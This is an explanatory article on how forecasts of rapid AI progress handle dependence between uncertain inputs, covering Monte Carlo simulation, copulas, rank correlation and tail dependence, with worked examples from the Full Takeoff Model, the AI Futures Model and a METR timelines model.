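# Dependence between uncertain inputs in forecasts of rapid AI progress

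## What does it mean for uncertain inputs to depend on each other?

Two uncertain quantities depend on each other when learning the value of one would change a reasonable guess about the other. Forecasts of artificial intelligence use many uncertain quantities as inputs, such as how much computing power a given capability will take or how much extra progress a doubling of research effort will produce. Researchers who forecast when AI will reach some level of ability, or how long takeoff (the period between two stated levels of capability) will last, commonly give each input a range and have a computer try thousands of combinations. Very rapid progress tends to come from the combinations in which several inputs favour speed at once. How often those combinations occur depends on the ranges and on an assumption the modeller has to make about whether values that favour speed tend to occur together.

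### Monte Carlo simulation and its default

Trying random combinations in this way is called Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller chooses a probability distribution for each input. The computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the model, records the result, and repeats the process. If 300 runs out of 10,000 end in a takeoff shorter than a year, the forecast probability of such a takeoff is 3%.

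The distribution of a single input is its marginal distribution. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values across all the inputs. The marginals can be worked out from the joint distribution, but not the other way round. Suppose two forecasters agree that input A has a 10% chance of being very high and that input B does too. They can still disagree about the chance that both are very high, which could be anything from zero to 10%. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines two inputs as independent if knowing the value of one would not help in guessing the other. In that case the probabilities multiply, so the chance that both are very high is 1%.

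Independence is also the default in a simulation. Unless the modeller specifies a dependence, the computer draws A and then draws B without using the value of A. *Copula*, a tutorial for the Python statistics library statsmodels, simulates the same two inputs with and without dependence. The marginal distributions are the same in both cases, so checking each input separately would not reveal which version the modeller had used.

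Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, sharply criticize risk analysts who assume independence even where they know it to be false. The reasons they list for this include "mathematical convenience and the laziness of the analyst" and a shortage of workable alternatives. They object that a lack of evidence about dependence is not evidence for independence. The middle of the resulting forecast may be about right while the probabilities of extreme outcomes are badly wrong. In one of their examples, a pressure tank has six components that can fail. If the failures are independent, the tank ruptures about 3.5 times in 100,000 uses. With no assumption about dependence, the same component figures allow anything from 3 to 14 in 100,000, so assuming independence gives an answer near the bottom of the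 possible range. *Independence Assumptions*, a set of forecasting course notes, cites predictions of the 2016 US presidential election as an example of the same mistake.

### Two inputs multiplied together

A forecast that multiplies two inputs, A and B, is enough to show the effect. Each input is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Each has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), so about two-thirds of the probability lies between a tenth of the median and ten times the median. How likely is the product to be more than a thousand times its median?

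Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the variance of a sum is

Var(log A + log B) = Var(log A) + Var(log B) + 2 × ρ × SD(log A) × SD(log B)

where SD is the standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between the two logarithms. Both standard deviations are 1 here, so the variance is 2 + 2ρ. With independent inputs ρ is zero and the standard deviation of the sum is √2, or 1.41 orders of magnitude. A thousandfold excess is three orders of magnitude, which is 2.12 standard deviations out, and a normal distribution has 1.7% of its probability beyond that point. If the logarithms are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to √3, or 1.73. The same threshold is now only 1.73 standard deviations away, and the chance of passing it is 4.2%.

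| Product exceeds its median by more than | Independent inputs | Correlation 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 24% | 28% | 1.2 |
| 100 times | 7.9% | 12.4% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 times | 1.7% | 4.2% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 times | 0.23% | 1.05% | 4.5 |

Correlation matters more for more extreme outcomes. It does not move the median, because the sum stays symmetric around the same centre, so a forecaster who reports only a median date would not see its effect. With other shapes of distribution, the median can shift a little. Dorsch (2025), in *Correlated Sampling Made Easy*, combined three inputs with differently shaped marginals, first independently and then with a correlation of 0.8. The median of the result rose from 1,053 to 1,115, while the 90th percentile rose from 1,874 to 2,656.

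Positive correlation widens the spread only if the inputs push the result the same way. If the forecast had divided A by B, the last term of the formula would have changed sign, and a correlation of 0.5 would have narrowed the range. This matters in models of AI progress because a high value can mean faster or slower progress, depending on the input. An input's fast direction is the end of its range that makes AI progress faster, which is the high end for the returns to software research and the low end for a doubling time (how long some quantity takes to double). Dependence makes very rapid progress more likely when it makes inputs tend toward their fast directions together, whatever the sign of the correlation between the raw numbers.

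### Three ways to measure correlation

The ρ in the formula is linear correlation, or Pearson correlation. It is the average product of the two inputs' deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) presents it as a natural measure for quantities whose joint distribution is normal or closely related to normal. Lognormal inputs are jointly normal only on a log scale.

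The same relationship can have very different linear correlations on different scales. In the example above, the linear correlation is 0.5 between the logarithms of the inputs but about 0.07 between the inputs themselves. Taking logarithms compresses large values, and without that a handful of enormous values dominates the means and standard deviations. If A and B ran in perfectly opposite order, their linear correlation on the ordinary scale would be about −0.005, which most people would read as no relationship. Ferson and colleagues give a milder case, in which the linear correlation between a uniform input and a lognormal one cannot exceed about 0.7, however tightly they move together.

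Rank correlation avoids the problem by using only the order of the values. Ruppert (2011), in *Copulas*, gives the two usual versions:

- Kendall's tau compares two independent draws of the pair. The draws agree if the one with the higher A also has the higher B. Tau is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree.
- Spearman's rho is the linear correlation between the percentiles of the two inputs (in a sample, between their ranks).

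Taking logarithms never changes which of two values is larger, so it changes neither Kendall's tau nor Spearman's rho. In the example, tau is one third, meaning that in two-thirds of pairs of draws, the draw with the higher value of one input also has the higher value of the other. Spearman's rho is about 0.48. Because the two measures give different numbers for the same relationship, a modeller who types "0.5" into a program needs to know which measure the program uses.

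### How a copula links the inputs

Percentiles give a way to separate the dependence from everything else. Suppose every drawn value is replaced by its percentile in its own marginal distribution. Each input then has the same flat distribution between 0 and 1, and only the relationship between the inputs remains. A copula is a joint distribution of such percentiles. Abe Sklar's theorem guarantees that the separation always works. In words, any joint distribution splits into its marginal distributions and a copula, and any copula can join any set of marginals. In symbols, for two inputs,

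F(a, b) = C(F₁(a), F₂(b))

Here F(a, b) is the probability that A is at most a and B is at most b, F₁ and F₂ convert values of A and B into percentiles, and C is the copula. If the inputs are independent, C(u, v) = u × v. Ruppert explains that, for continuous inputs, the copula contains all the information about dependence and none about each input's own distribution.

A simulation applies the theorem in reverse, going from percentiles to inputs. Dorsch's method starts with normal variables because they are easy to draw with any chosen correlation. If one draw gives the pair 1.3 and 0.8, these are the 90th and 79th percentiles of the standard normal distribution. The computer then looks up the 90th percentile of A and the 79th percentile of B. If A is the lognormal input from before, with a median of 1, its value is about 20. If B is a number of years spread evenly between 2 and 12, its value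 is 9.9. Over thousands of draws, each input keeps the exact marginal distribution the modeller chose, and high values of A tend to occur with high values of B.

Modellers who start from jointly normal variables are choosing one particular copula, the Gaussian, often without noticing. Ferson and colleagues point out that simulation methods that accept a correlation coefficient must still use one of the infinitely many patterns of dependence with that coefficient, and that this choice is usually unstated.

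### Same correlation, different corners

The coefficient doesn't fully describe how two inputs depend on each other. To illustrate, 10,000 draws can be plotted as dots on a square, with the percentile of A on the horizontal axis and the percentile of B on the vertical axis. If the inputs are independent, the dots cover the square evenly, and about 100 of them fall in the top right corner, where both inputs are above their 90th percentile. Suppose we re-pair the values of those 100 dots, matching the highest A with the highest B, the second highest with the second highest, and so on, and leave the other 9,900 as they are. Each input still has the same set of values, so the marginals don't change.

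We can also start from the even spread and do the same re-pairing in a square of equal size around the middle, between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho are both about 0.0001, the same as when we re-paired the corner, because only comparisons between dots inside the square change, and they change by the same amount wherever the square sits. But both inputs are above their 99th percentile in about 10 of every 10,000 draws when the corner is re-paired, compared with about 1 in 10,000 when the middle is re-paired, as under independence.

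In a less contrived-looking example, Ferson and colleagues took two inputs, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25, and drew ten patterns of dependence between them, all with a linear correlation of zero or very close to it. The chance that the sum was about 14 or less ranged from zero to almost 30%, depending on the pattern.

A measure that looks only at the corner is the tail dependence coefficient. Its upper version is

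λ = the limit, as q approaches 1, of P(B is above its q-th quantile, given that A is above its own q-th quantile)

where the q-th quantile is the value with a share q of the distribution below it. In the picture with the tidy corner, take all the dots with A above its 95th percentile. A tenth of them lie in the small square, and each of those has a B as extreme as its A. Move the line to the 99th percentile, or the 99.9th, and the share is still a tenth, so λ is 0.1. In the picture with the tidy middle the share is 5% at the 95th percentile and 1% at the 99th, and it goes on shrinking to zero. The lower version does the same for the bottom-left corner. Either coefficient runs from 0 to 1 for any pair of inputs, and it depends only on the copula.

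Since λ is a limit, it describes outcomes more extreme than any simulation draws. Two copulas with λ equal to zero can still differ a good deal at the 95th percentile. The joint exceedance probability is more direct for a forecast. It is the chance that both inputs lie above a stated percentile in the same draw. For a copula C and a percentile q written as a fraction, it equals 1 − 2q + C(q, q). Dividing it by 1 − q gives the conditional probability whose limit is λ.

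If high values of both inputs speed up AI progress, the dots where both inputs favour fast progress are in the top-right corner of the scatter plot. If one input is a doubling time, shorter values mean faster progress, so those dots are in the top left or the bottom right, depending on which axis shows the doubling time. The modeller can move them back to the top right by restating the doubling time as a growth rate, which reverses its percentiles and flips the sign of any rank correlation with the other input.

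### Variation and ignorance

The dots so far could represent either variation in a quantity or ignorance of its value. Wind loads on a building vary from storm to storm, and an engineer can record them. The strength of a particular beam is a single number that the engineer does not know. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) calls the variation aleatory uncertainty and attributes it to the structure itself. It calls the ignorance epistemic uncertainty and attributes it to the person studying the structure. More data can reduce the ignorance but not the variation. Where to draw the line between them is partly a modelling choice. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) draws it according to whether the modeller sees a possibility of reducing the uncertainty.

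When quantities vary, dependence is a pattern in events, such as gales and high tides coming together. When the unknowns are fixed, there is no such pattern to observe, but a forecaster's uncertainties about them can still be strongly linked. Suppose an engineer has two backup pumps of the same make, and thinks the chance of such a pump failing when needed is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, with equal odds. Suppose too that, whatever the true rate is, one pump's failure has no influence on the other's. Because the same unknown rate applies to both pumps, the chance that both fail is the average of the two squared rates, or about 5 in 100,000. Squaring the average rate of 0.55% instead gives about 3 in 100,000, which is too low.

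Nuclear engineers call this a state-of-knowledge correlation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advises plant operators to include its effect when they calculate risk, or to justify leaving it out as negligible.

AI forecasts mostly involve dependence of this kind. The returns to software research, once defined precisely enough, have some true value, and so does the amount of computing power needed for a given capability with a given set of methods. A forecaster's guesses about these values can be wrong together because they rest on the same evidence. If the historical record of AI training runs exaggerates how quickly software has improved, every input estimated from that record will be off in a related way. The dots in the square are then possibilities, only one of which is real, and waiting will not produce a second draw. The forecaster has to ask how far she would revise her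 distribution for one input if she learned that another lay at its 95th percentile in the fast direction.

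## How do published AI forecasts link their inputs?

Forecasters of AI progress handle dependence between inputs in three ways. Some draw every input independently. Some build dependence into the model, by ruling out impossible combinations or by letting one input drive several stages of the forecast. Others choose correlation coefficients directly. Many models mix these methods, and quantities in a forecast can be strongly dependent even if the forecaster never enters a correlation.

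### Independent draws

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) forecasts when AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research and development (R&D), with a median date of 2032. In the model, the fraction of R&D that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows. Kwa fixes the future growth of computing power and of the human workforce in advance. He samples the steepness of the S-curve, the fraction of R&D already automated in January 2026 (25% to 50%), and β, which measures how quickly software research gets harder as software improves (0.3 to 1). He draws each of these parameters independently from a triangular distribution, in which probability rises linearly to a peak and then falls linearly to zero.

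Two exponents in the model, α and ζ, are still dependent. Research output is proportional to labour raised to the power α and computing power raised to the power ζ. Kwa draws the sum of the exponents (0.8 to 1) and labour's share of that sum (0.12 to 0.35), then calculates α and ζ from these, and he notes that the results are not independent. If both triangular distributions peak in the middle of their ranges, the linear correlation between α and ζ is about −0.65, because a larger share for labour leaves a smaller one for computing power. Another modeller could draw α and ζ independently over similar ranges and get a different joint distribution. Both modellers could truthfully describe their inputs as independent, so readers need to know which quantities each one drew to interpret that description.

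Assuming that the inputs are independent also affects the late end of Kwa's forecast. He concludes that 99% automation would come after 2036 only if AI's share of the work responds slowly to gains in effective compute and research also gets harder quickly. If "slowly" means that going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold gain, and "quickly" means that β is above 0.9, then symmetric triangular distributions give probabilities of about 10% and 4%. Under independence, both happen in 0.4% of runs. If every run with β above 0.9 also had slow automation, both would happen in 4% of runs.

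### A limit on one input

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) forecasts how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to readily automate all of them. Davidson explained more about how he linked his inputs than many later forecasters have, though his Full Takeoff Model is now mostly of historical interest because computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed.

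Two inputs matter most for takeoff speed in Davidson's analysis. One is the training requirement, the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. His median estimate is 10³⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) using 2020 algorithms. The other is the gap between that requirement and the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform 20% of those tasks. His best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), and he considers anything from about 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible.

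The full training requirement limits how large the gap between it and the requirement for the 20% level can be. Davidson judged that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would not have been enough for the 20% level, so the gap must be smaller than nine orders of magnitude if the full requirement is 10³⁶ operations, and smaller than four if it is 10³¹.

Davidson enforced this limit by resampling. Whenever a draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of R&D, the computer kept the training requirement and redrew the other inputs. Suppose the training requirement is either three or nine orders of magnitude above present AI and the gap is either two or six, with each value equally likely and the two inputs drawn independently. A gap of six is too large for a requirement of three, so whenever the computer draws that pair, it redraws the gap until it gets two. Half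 of all runs then combine the low requirement with the small gap, compared with a quarter without the limit. This redrawing alone gives the two inputs a linear correlation of 0.58.

Unlike a copula, the limit also changes the marginal distribution of the gap. In the example, the share of runs with the small gap rises from 50% to 75%. In Davidson's simulation, the median gap fell from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 (from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000), which shortened the median takeoff from about five years to about four. A reader who checks only the distributions Davidson entered would therefore misjudge the gaps the simulation used.

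If the computer in the example redrew both inputs, the share of runs with the low requirement would fall from a half to a third. Davidson kept the training requirement fixed because he had taken its distribution from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report. Cotra had already adjusted that distribution for the fact that transformative AI did not seem close, so redrawing the requirement would have counted the same evidence twice.

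### Correlations on top of the limit

Davidson also specified correlations between inputs. The strongest was between the growth rates of investment in different parts of AI. He expected that if spending on software research rises quickly, spending on hardware research will too. He gave a medium correlation to the training requirement and the gap, because a compute-intensive method of training might be necessary for the hardest tasks but not for the first 20%. He also gave a medium correlation to the training requirement and investment growth, because a low requirement means spending starts from a lower base and has more room to grow.

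This last correlation is negative in raw numbers, but it still pairs values that both speed up progress. The gap is harder to classify as fast or slow. With the training requirement held fixed, a smaller gap shortens takeoff but delays full automation, because the AI systems that could speed up research arrive later. Linking low requirements with small gaps therefore makes very short takeoffs more common, but the two inputs partly offset each other in the date of full automation. In the same set of runs, the correlation can thus widen the forecast for takeoff length and narrow the one for the date of full automation.

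Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Epoch AI coded the model and ran 10,000 samples for the main analysis. According to the instructions for the public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, users adjust the correlations in a spreadsheet tab called "rank_correlation_between_buckets". The instructions do not specify the copula or whether the coefficients are Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho. With a Gaussian copula, a coefficient of 0.5 would correspond to a correlation between the underlying normal variables of 0.71 if it were Kendall's tau and 0.52 if it were Spearman's rho. With another copula, neither figure would determine how often the inputs reach extreme values together.

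Epoch AI and Davidson also describe the marginal distributions of his inputs differently. Epoch AI describes his "conservative" and "aggressive" values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of each input, which leaves a tenth of the probability outside them, but Davidson describes a sampling method that never goes outside them. He thought he had probably set the correlations too high, which would exaggerate extreme outcomes, and he noted that truncating the ranges would have the opposite effect. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, because truncation removes extreme values of single inputs, while correlation changes how often fairly extreme values of several inputs occur together.

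Davidson used both the resampling rule and the correlations to get these takeoff times, in years, for runs that reached full automation by 2100. He did a second set of runs with a much lower median training requirement.

| Percentile of takeoff time | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement about 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 |
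| 99th | 28 | 20 |

Davidson traced most of the takeoffs shorter than a year to combinations of inputs. In many of those runs, the gap was small and developers were still using a small fraction of the world's AI chips for their largest training run, so they could cross most of the gap just by using more of the existing chips. A low training requirement makes both conditions more likely, because AI reaches the 20% level before that fraction has had time to grow. The other source he named was that AI might already be doing much of the R&D when takeoff begins. The percentiles do not separate the effect of the correlations he entered from the effects of the limit or the model's equations.

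### Parameters that act in more than one stage

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. The forecasts behind it used separate simulations for timelines and for takeoff. Jurkovic and Lifland published the code in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*. The timelines simulation estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, an AI system that can match a company's best programmers while working much faster and in many copies. One of its two methods extends the trend in time horizons (the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that AI can complete). The other adds estimates of the gaps that remain after AI does well on existing benchmarks.

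The takeoff simulation divides the path from a superhuman coder to superintelligence into steps. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work. They based some of the human-only times on a single number for the returns to software research, which they had inferred from their estimate for the first step. An error in that first estimate would carry over into several later ones.

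Jurkovic and Lifland kept the AI speed-ups at fixed values for lack of time. If they had drawn one uncertain factor per run and applied it to all the speed-ups, a high draw would have shortened every step in that run, making the steps dependent without an explicit correlation. Holding the speed-ups fixed removes that source of very short and very long takeoffs. Readers need to check the scripts to see whether the draws for the other inputs are linked, because the instructions that come with the code don't cover this.

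In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both simulations with a single one, the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters by METR's count. Each run simulates the automation of coding, then of research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and then further progress toward superintelligence. Because one run covers both timelines and takeoff, a parameter that speeds up the early stages can speed up the later ones too.

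The developers compare takeoffs using a ratio, b. Imagine that AI does all the research, and that only its research taste improves, with no further gains in coding or computing power. Then b is the time AI takes to double its speed-up of research, divided by the time the previous doubling took. It depends on two quantities: m, the number of doublings of research taste gained for each doubling of effective compute, and β, which again measures how quickly software research gets harder. Software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to itself raised to the power m − β, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before. Research taste doubles once for every 1/m doublings of efficiency, which gives

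b = 2^(β/m − 1)

If m equals β, every doubling takes the same time. In the median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The median settings of the AI 2027 simulation gave a b of about 0.7, which the new model produces only if m is about twice β.

The developers are very uncertain about these quantities. With Eli Lifland's parameter settings, doublings get faster (b is below 1) in 38% of runs, and b is below 0.7 in 17%. These percentages differ from the chance of a short takeoff because computing power and coding also improve during a run. With the same settings, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year. Lifland's own estimate, after allowing for what the model leaves out, was 30%.

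### Early automation and fast takeoff

Among the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have b below 0.7, about twice the share among all runs. The developers gave two reasons for this. Some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after a superhuman coder arrives, and the developers also specified correlations between the parameters that govern how quickly coding ability improves and those that govern how quickly research taste improves.

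β probably belongs to the group with effects in both periods. When β is low, extra research effort keeps paying off for longer, so automation brings the superhuman coder forward and also lowers b. This would happen even if the computer drew every parameter independently. The specified correlations produce a similar pattern by a different route. A run with fast growth in coding ability tends to have fast growth in research taste because the developers judged that the two go together.

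The published figures do not show how much of the difference between 17% and 35% comes from each source. When the developers announced the model, they said they had specified correlations but did not give the coefficients, the copula or the sampling method. Rerunning the simulation with the specified correlations set to zero and the marginals unchanged could separate the two sources. If, for illustration, 28% of the runs with a superhuman coder in 2027 still had b below 0.7, shared parameters would account for the rise from 17% to 28%, and the specified correlations would account for the rise from 28% to 35%. The overall 17% should barely change, unless the developers had also correlated the parameters that determine b with each other.

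The total strength of the link is easier to estimate. If 5% to 10% of all runs reach a superhuman coder in 2027, and a Gaussian copula describes how early arrival and low b are related, a moderate correlation of about 0.3 would be enough to raise the share of aggressive runs among the early ones from 17% to 35%. This holds whatever mixture of assumptions produced the correlation.

The length of takeoff also depends on its starting date for a reason that b does not capture. An early user of the model noticed that changing the setting for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier also increased the time from automated coding to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. To test whether the later start was responsible, one of the developers delayed automated coding to around the beginning of 2040 in two ways, once with that setting and once by slowing the present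 growth of time horizons. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases. He attributed the longer takeoff to computing power growing more slowly by then, though he thought the shape of the automation curve might also contribute. Here one input affects the length of takeoff by moving it to a period when another input has a different value.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, has said he is unsure that the resulting link between short timelines and fast takeoff is correct. Since then, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, April 2026) has moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo listed new data and new estimates of individual inputs as the reasons, but not a change in the correlations.

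The update shows how one piece of evidence can change two inputs. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and the time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, contributed to both changes because its measured time horizon fitted the faster trend and its quality persuaded him that a shorter time horizon would be enough.

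### Models with fewer links

Like the Full Takeoff Model, Epoch AI's GATE uses a training requirement and a growing share of automated tasks. It also models how automation changes the wider economy and how those changes affect investment in AI. With its parameters set to their medians, it forecasts that AI will first be able to do nearly all cognitive work in 2034. A single run like this doesn't sample its inputs, so it involves no choice of correlations. Its result can also differ from the median of a full simulation. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's best-guess inputs gave a takeoff of about five years, while the median across his 10,000 runs was 2.9 years.

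Peter Wildeford's narrower model extends the trend in time horizons and allows successive doublings to become easier or harder, but it does not include automation of AI research or changes in the growth of labour or computing power. It therefore lacks the kind of feedback that links early progress to later progress in the AI Futures Model. The current doubling time and the change in later doublings can still be dependent, because a forecaster who fits a curve to past time horizons estimates both from the same few points. If random error makes the curve bend upward too sharply, the forecaster will overestimate both the current speed and the future acceleration.

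The correlation between current and later growth can also depend on why growth recently sped up. One of the AI Futures Model's developers considered two explanations for the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. It could be the start of a lasting acceleration, in which case faster growth now suggests faster growth later. Or it could come from companies expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at a pace they cannot sustain, in which case faster growth now suggests a later slowdown. He leaned toward the second, partly because progress on other benchmarks had also sped up. Because the two explanations imply correlations of opposite sign between the same two inputs, a simulation that gives both some weight would need to draw the explanation first, as a shared parameter, and then the inputs. A single correlation coefficient could not reproduce this dependence.

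| Way of linking inputs | How it works | Examples | Effect on extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | The computer draws each input without using the others | The eight parameters of Kwa's 2026 model | The chance that several inputs are extreme together is the product of their separate chances; quantities calculated from the draws can still be dependent |
| Constraints or shared parameters | The modeller rejects impossible combinations, or one input acts in several parts of the model | The limit on the gap in the Full Takeoff Model; parameters that act before and after a superhuman coder in the AI Futures Model | Follows from the model's equations and can be strong in one corner only; a constraint also changes the marginals |
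| Specified correlations | The modeller chooses coefficients for pairs or groups of inputs | Investment growth rates in the Full Takeoff Model; coding ability and research taste in the AI Futures Model | Depends on the coefficient and on the copula, which the modeller may not state |

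## Does a Gaussian copula understate joint extremes?

A Gaussian copula can make joint extremes too rare, depending on the inputs. At the percentiles that matter in a forecast, a Gaussian copula with a moderate correlation makes joint extremes several times as common as they would be under independence, which may or may not be enough. The usual criticism is that its tail dependence coefficient is zero for any correlation below 1. That is weak evidence of a problem in a forecast, because the coefficient describes only the limit as the percentiles become more extreme.

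### The formula and the sampling steps

For two inputs, the Gaussian copula is

C(u, v) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v))

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentile into the matching value of a standard normal variable, so the 95th percentile becomes 1.645. Φ_ρ is the joint distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. With more than two inputs, a matrix of pairwise correlations replaces ρ. These correlations are between the normal variables, not the inputs themselves.

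Dorsch's method, described earlier, samples from a Gaussian copula. It draws correlated normal values, converts them to percentiles and finds the value at each percentile in the matching input's marginal distribution. For two inputs, it first draws two independent standard normal values, Z and E. It then uses Z for the first input and ρZ + √(1 − ρ²)E for the second, where ρ is the correlation between the two normal values. If ρ is 0.5, Z is 1.3 and E is 0.17, the correlated values are 1.3 and about 0.8.

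*Q7 Copulas and Dependence*, a worked example in the programming language R, uses one line of code to draw the correlated values and another to convert them to percentiles.

### Software that asks only for rank correlations

Many modellers use a Gaussian copula, or something close to it, without writing down this formula, because they use a method that Iman and Conover developed for simulations of nuclear waste buried in salt. They described it in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1980) and published it as a journal article in 1982. Some inputs to the simulations, such as the hydraulic properties of the rock and the time groundwater takes to reach the waste, were clearly related.

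The computer first draws all the values of every input independently. It then fills a second table of the same size with stand-in numbers called scores, where each column is a shuffled copy of the same list. Multiplying this table by a suitable matrix mixes the columns so that they have exactly the target correlations. Finally, it rearranges each input's values to match the order of its column of scores. If the largest score is in row seven, the input's largest value goes into the seventh run.

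The method changes only which values occur together, so every marginal distribution stays unchanged. The rank correlations come out close to their targets. In Iman and Conover's first example, with only 15 runs, a target of 0.75 came out as 0.70. In a larger example, with 15 inputs and 100 runs, all 105 pairwise correlations were within 0.036 of their targets.

The pattern of dependence comes from the scores. The 1980 report used the whole numbers from 1 up to the number of runs. According to Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices*, a guide for users of risk software, Iman and Conover found that these scores gave odd scatter plots, pinched in the middle and fanned out at the ends. Scores taken from a normal distribution, which the guide describes using, gave natural-looking ellipses. Weighted sums of independent normal variables are jointly normal, so the mixed scores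 are very nearly jointly normal, and inputs arranged in the same order have very nearly a Gaussian copula.

The choice of scores makes little difference to how often inputs are extreme together. With two inputs, a coefficient of 0.5 and many runs, both inputs fall in their top 5% in 1.13% of runs using whole-number scores and 1.22% using normal scores.

Vose Software reports that most risk analysis programs now offer rank correlation, and that the user supplies only the distributions and a coefficient between −1 and 1. CenterSpace's commercial numerical library and the R function *cornode* also use Iman and Conover's method. The Full Takeoff Model's spreadsheet takes rank correlations as inputs. If the model's code uses either Iman and Conover's method or correlated normal draws, its copula is Gaussian or close to it.

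### Why the tail dependence coefficient is zero

*Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (Sibuya, 1960) showed that when two variables are jointly normal with a correlation below 1, the probability that one exceeds a high threshold, given that the other does, falls to zero as the threshold rises. This limit, λ, depends only on the copula, so it is also zero for any two inputs with such a Gaussian copula, whatever their marginals.

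A short argument shows why. Let z be the threshold on the normal scale. If both variables are above z, their sum is above 2z. The sum has a standard deviation of √(2 + 2ρ), as in the earlier example of two inputs multiplied together, so dividing by it gives

P(both above z) ≤ P(a single standard normal variable is above z × √(2/(1 + ρ)))

When ρ is below 1, the multiplier √(2/(1 + ρ)) is above 1. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.155, so both variables can pass z only if a single normal variable passes a point 15.5% further out. Normal tails thin out faster the further out they go, so the same percentage increase reduces the probability by a larger factor as z rises. The chance of passing 1.155z is 58% of the chance of passing z when z is at the 95th percentile, but only 9% when z is at the 99.99th, and this ratio keeps falling toward zero. The argument doesn't apply at a correlation of exactly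 1, because the multiplier is then 1.

λ compares the two inputs at the same percentile, so it could in principle miss stronger dependence at unequal ones. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, proved that this does not happen with a Gaussian copula, for which the equal-percentile measures are already the largest available. For example, under independence there is a 0.25% chance that both inputs are in their top 5%, and the same chance that A is in its top 1% while B is in its top 25%. With a correlation of 0.5, the first chance rises to 1.22%, while the second cannot exceed 1%.

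### Dependence at the percentiles a forecast uses

Ruppert takes a coefficient of zero to mean that the two variables behave as if they were independent in the extreme tail. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* warns against this reading and gives the Gaussian copula as a counterexample. The term that links the two variables in the joint normal density does not generally become negligible, however large the variables are. The figures for a correlation of 0.5 support the warning.

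| Both inputs above their | Independent inputs | Gaussian copula | Ratio | Chance for the second input, given the first (Gaussian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1% | 3.2% | 3.2 | 32% |
| 95th percentile | 0.25% | 1.22% | 4.9 | 24% |
| 99th percentile | 0.01% | 0.129% | 13 | 13% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.0001% | 0.0054% | 54 | 5.4% |

The last column falls toward zero, as Sibuya's result requires, dropping from 24% at the 95th percentile to 13% at the 99th. Under independence it would drop from 5% to 1%, so the relative gap between the two assumptions widens. In 10,000 runs, both inputs exceed their 99th percentiles about 13 times, compared with once under independence. Both exceed their 99.9th percentiles about once in 18,000 runs, so a simulation of ordinary size will often contain no such run.

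The same pattern appears in a Gaussian copula fitted to basketball statistics. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) divided how often points, rebounds and assists are all high under the copula by how often they would all be high under independence, and found that this ratio rose with the percentile.

Since λ is zero both for independent inputs and for a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9, it cannot tell them apart. Ledford and Tawn (1996), in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values*, proposed a second measure, η, which describes how quickly joint extremes become rare:

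P(both above the q-th quantile) ≈ L × (1 − q)^(1/η)

L is a factor that changes only slowly as q approaches 1. For independent inputs η is 1/2, so the exponent is 2 and the probabilities multiply. If λ is above zero, η is 1, and joint extremes become rare no faster than extremes of a single input. For a Gaussian copula,

η = (1 + ρ)/2

The inequality used to explain Sibuya's result points to the same value. Far out in a normal tail, multiplying the threshold by c changes the tail probability from p to roughly p^(c²). Here c² is 2/(1 + ρ), which equals 1/η.

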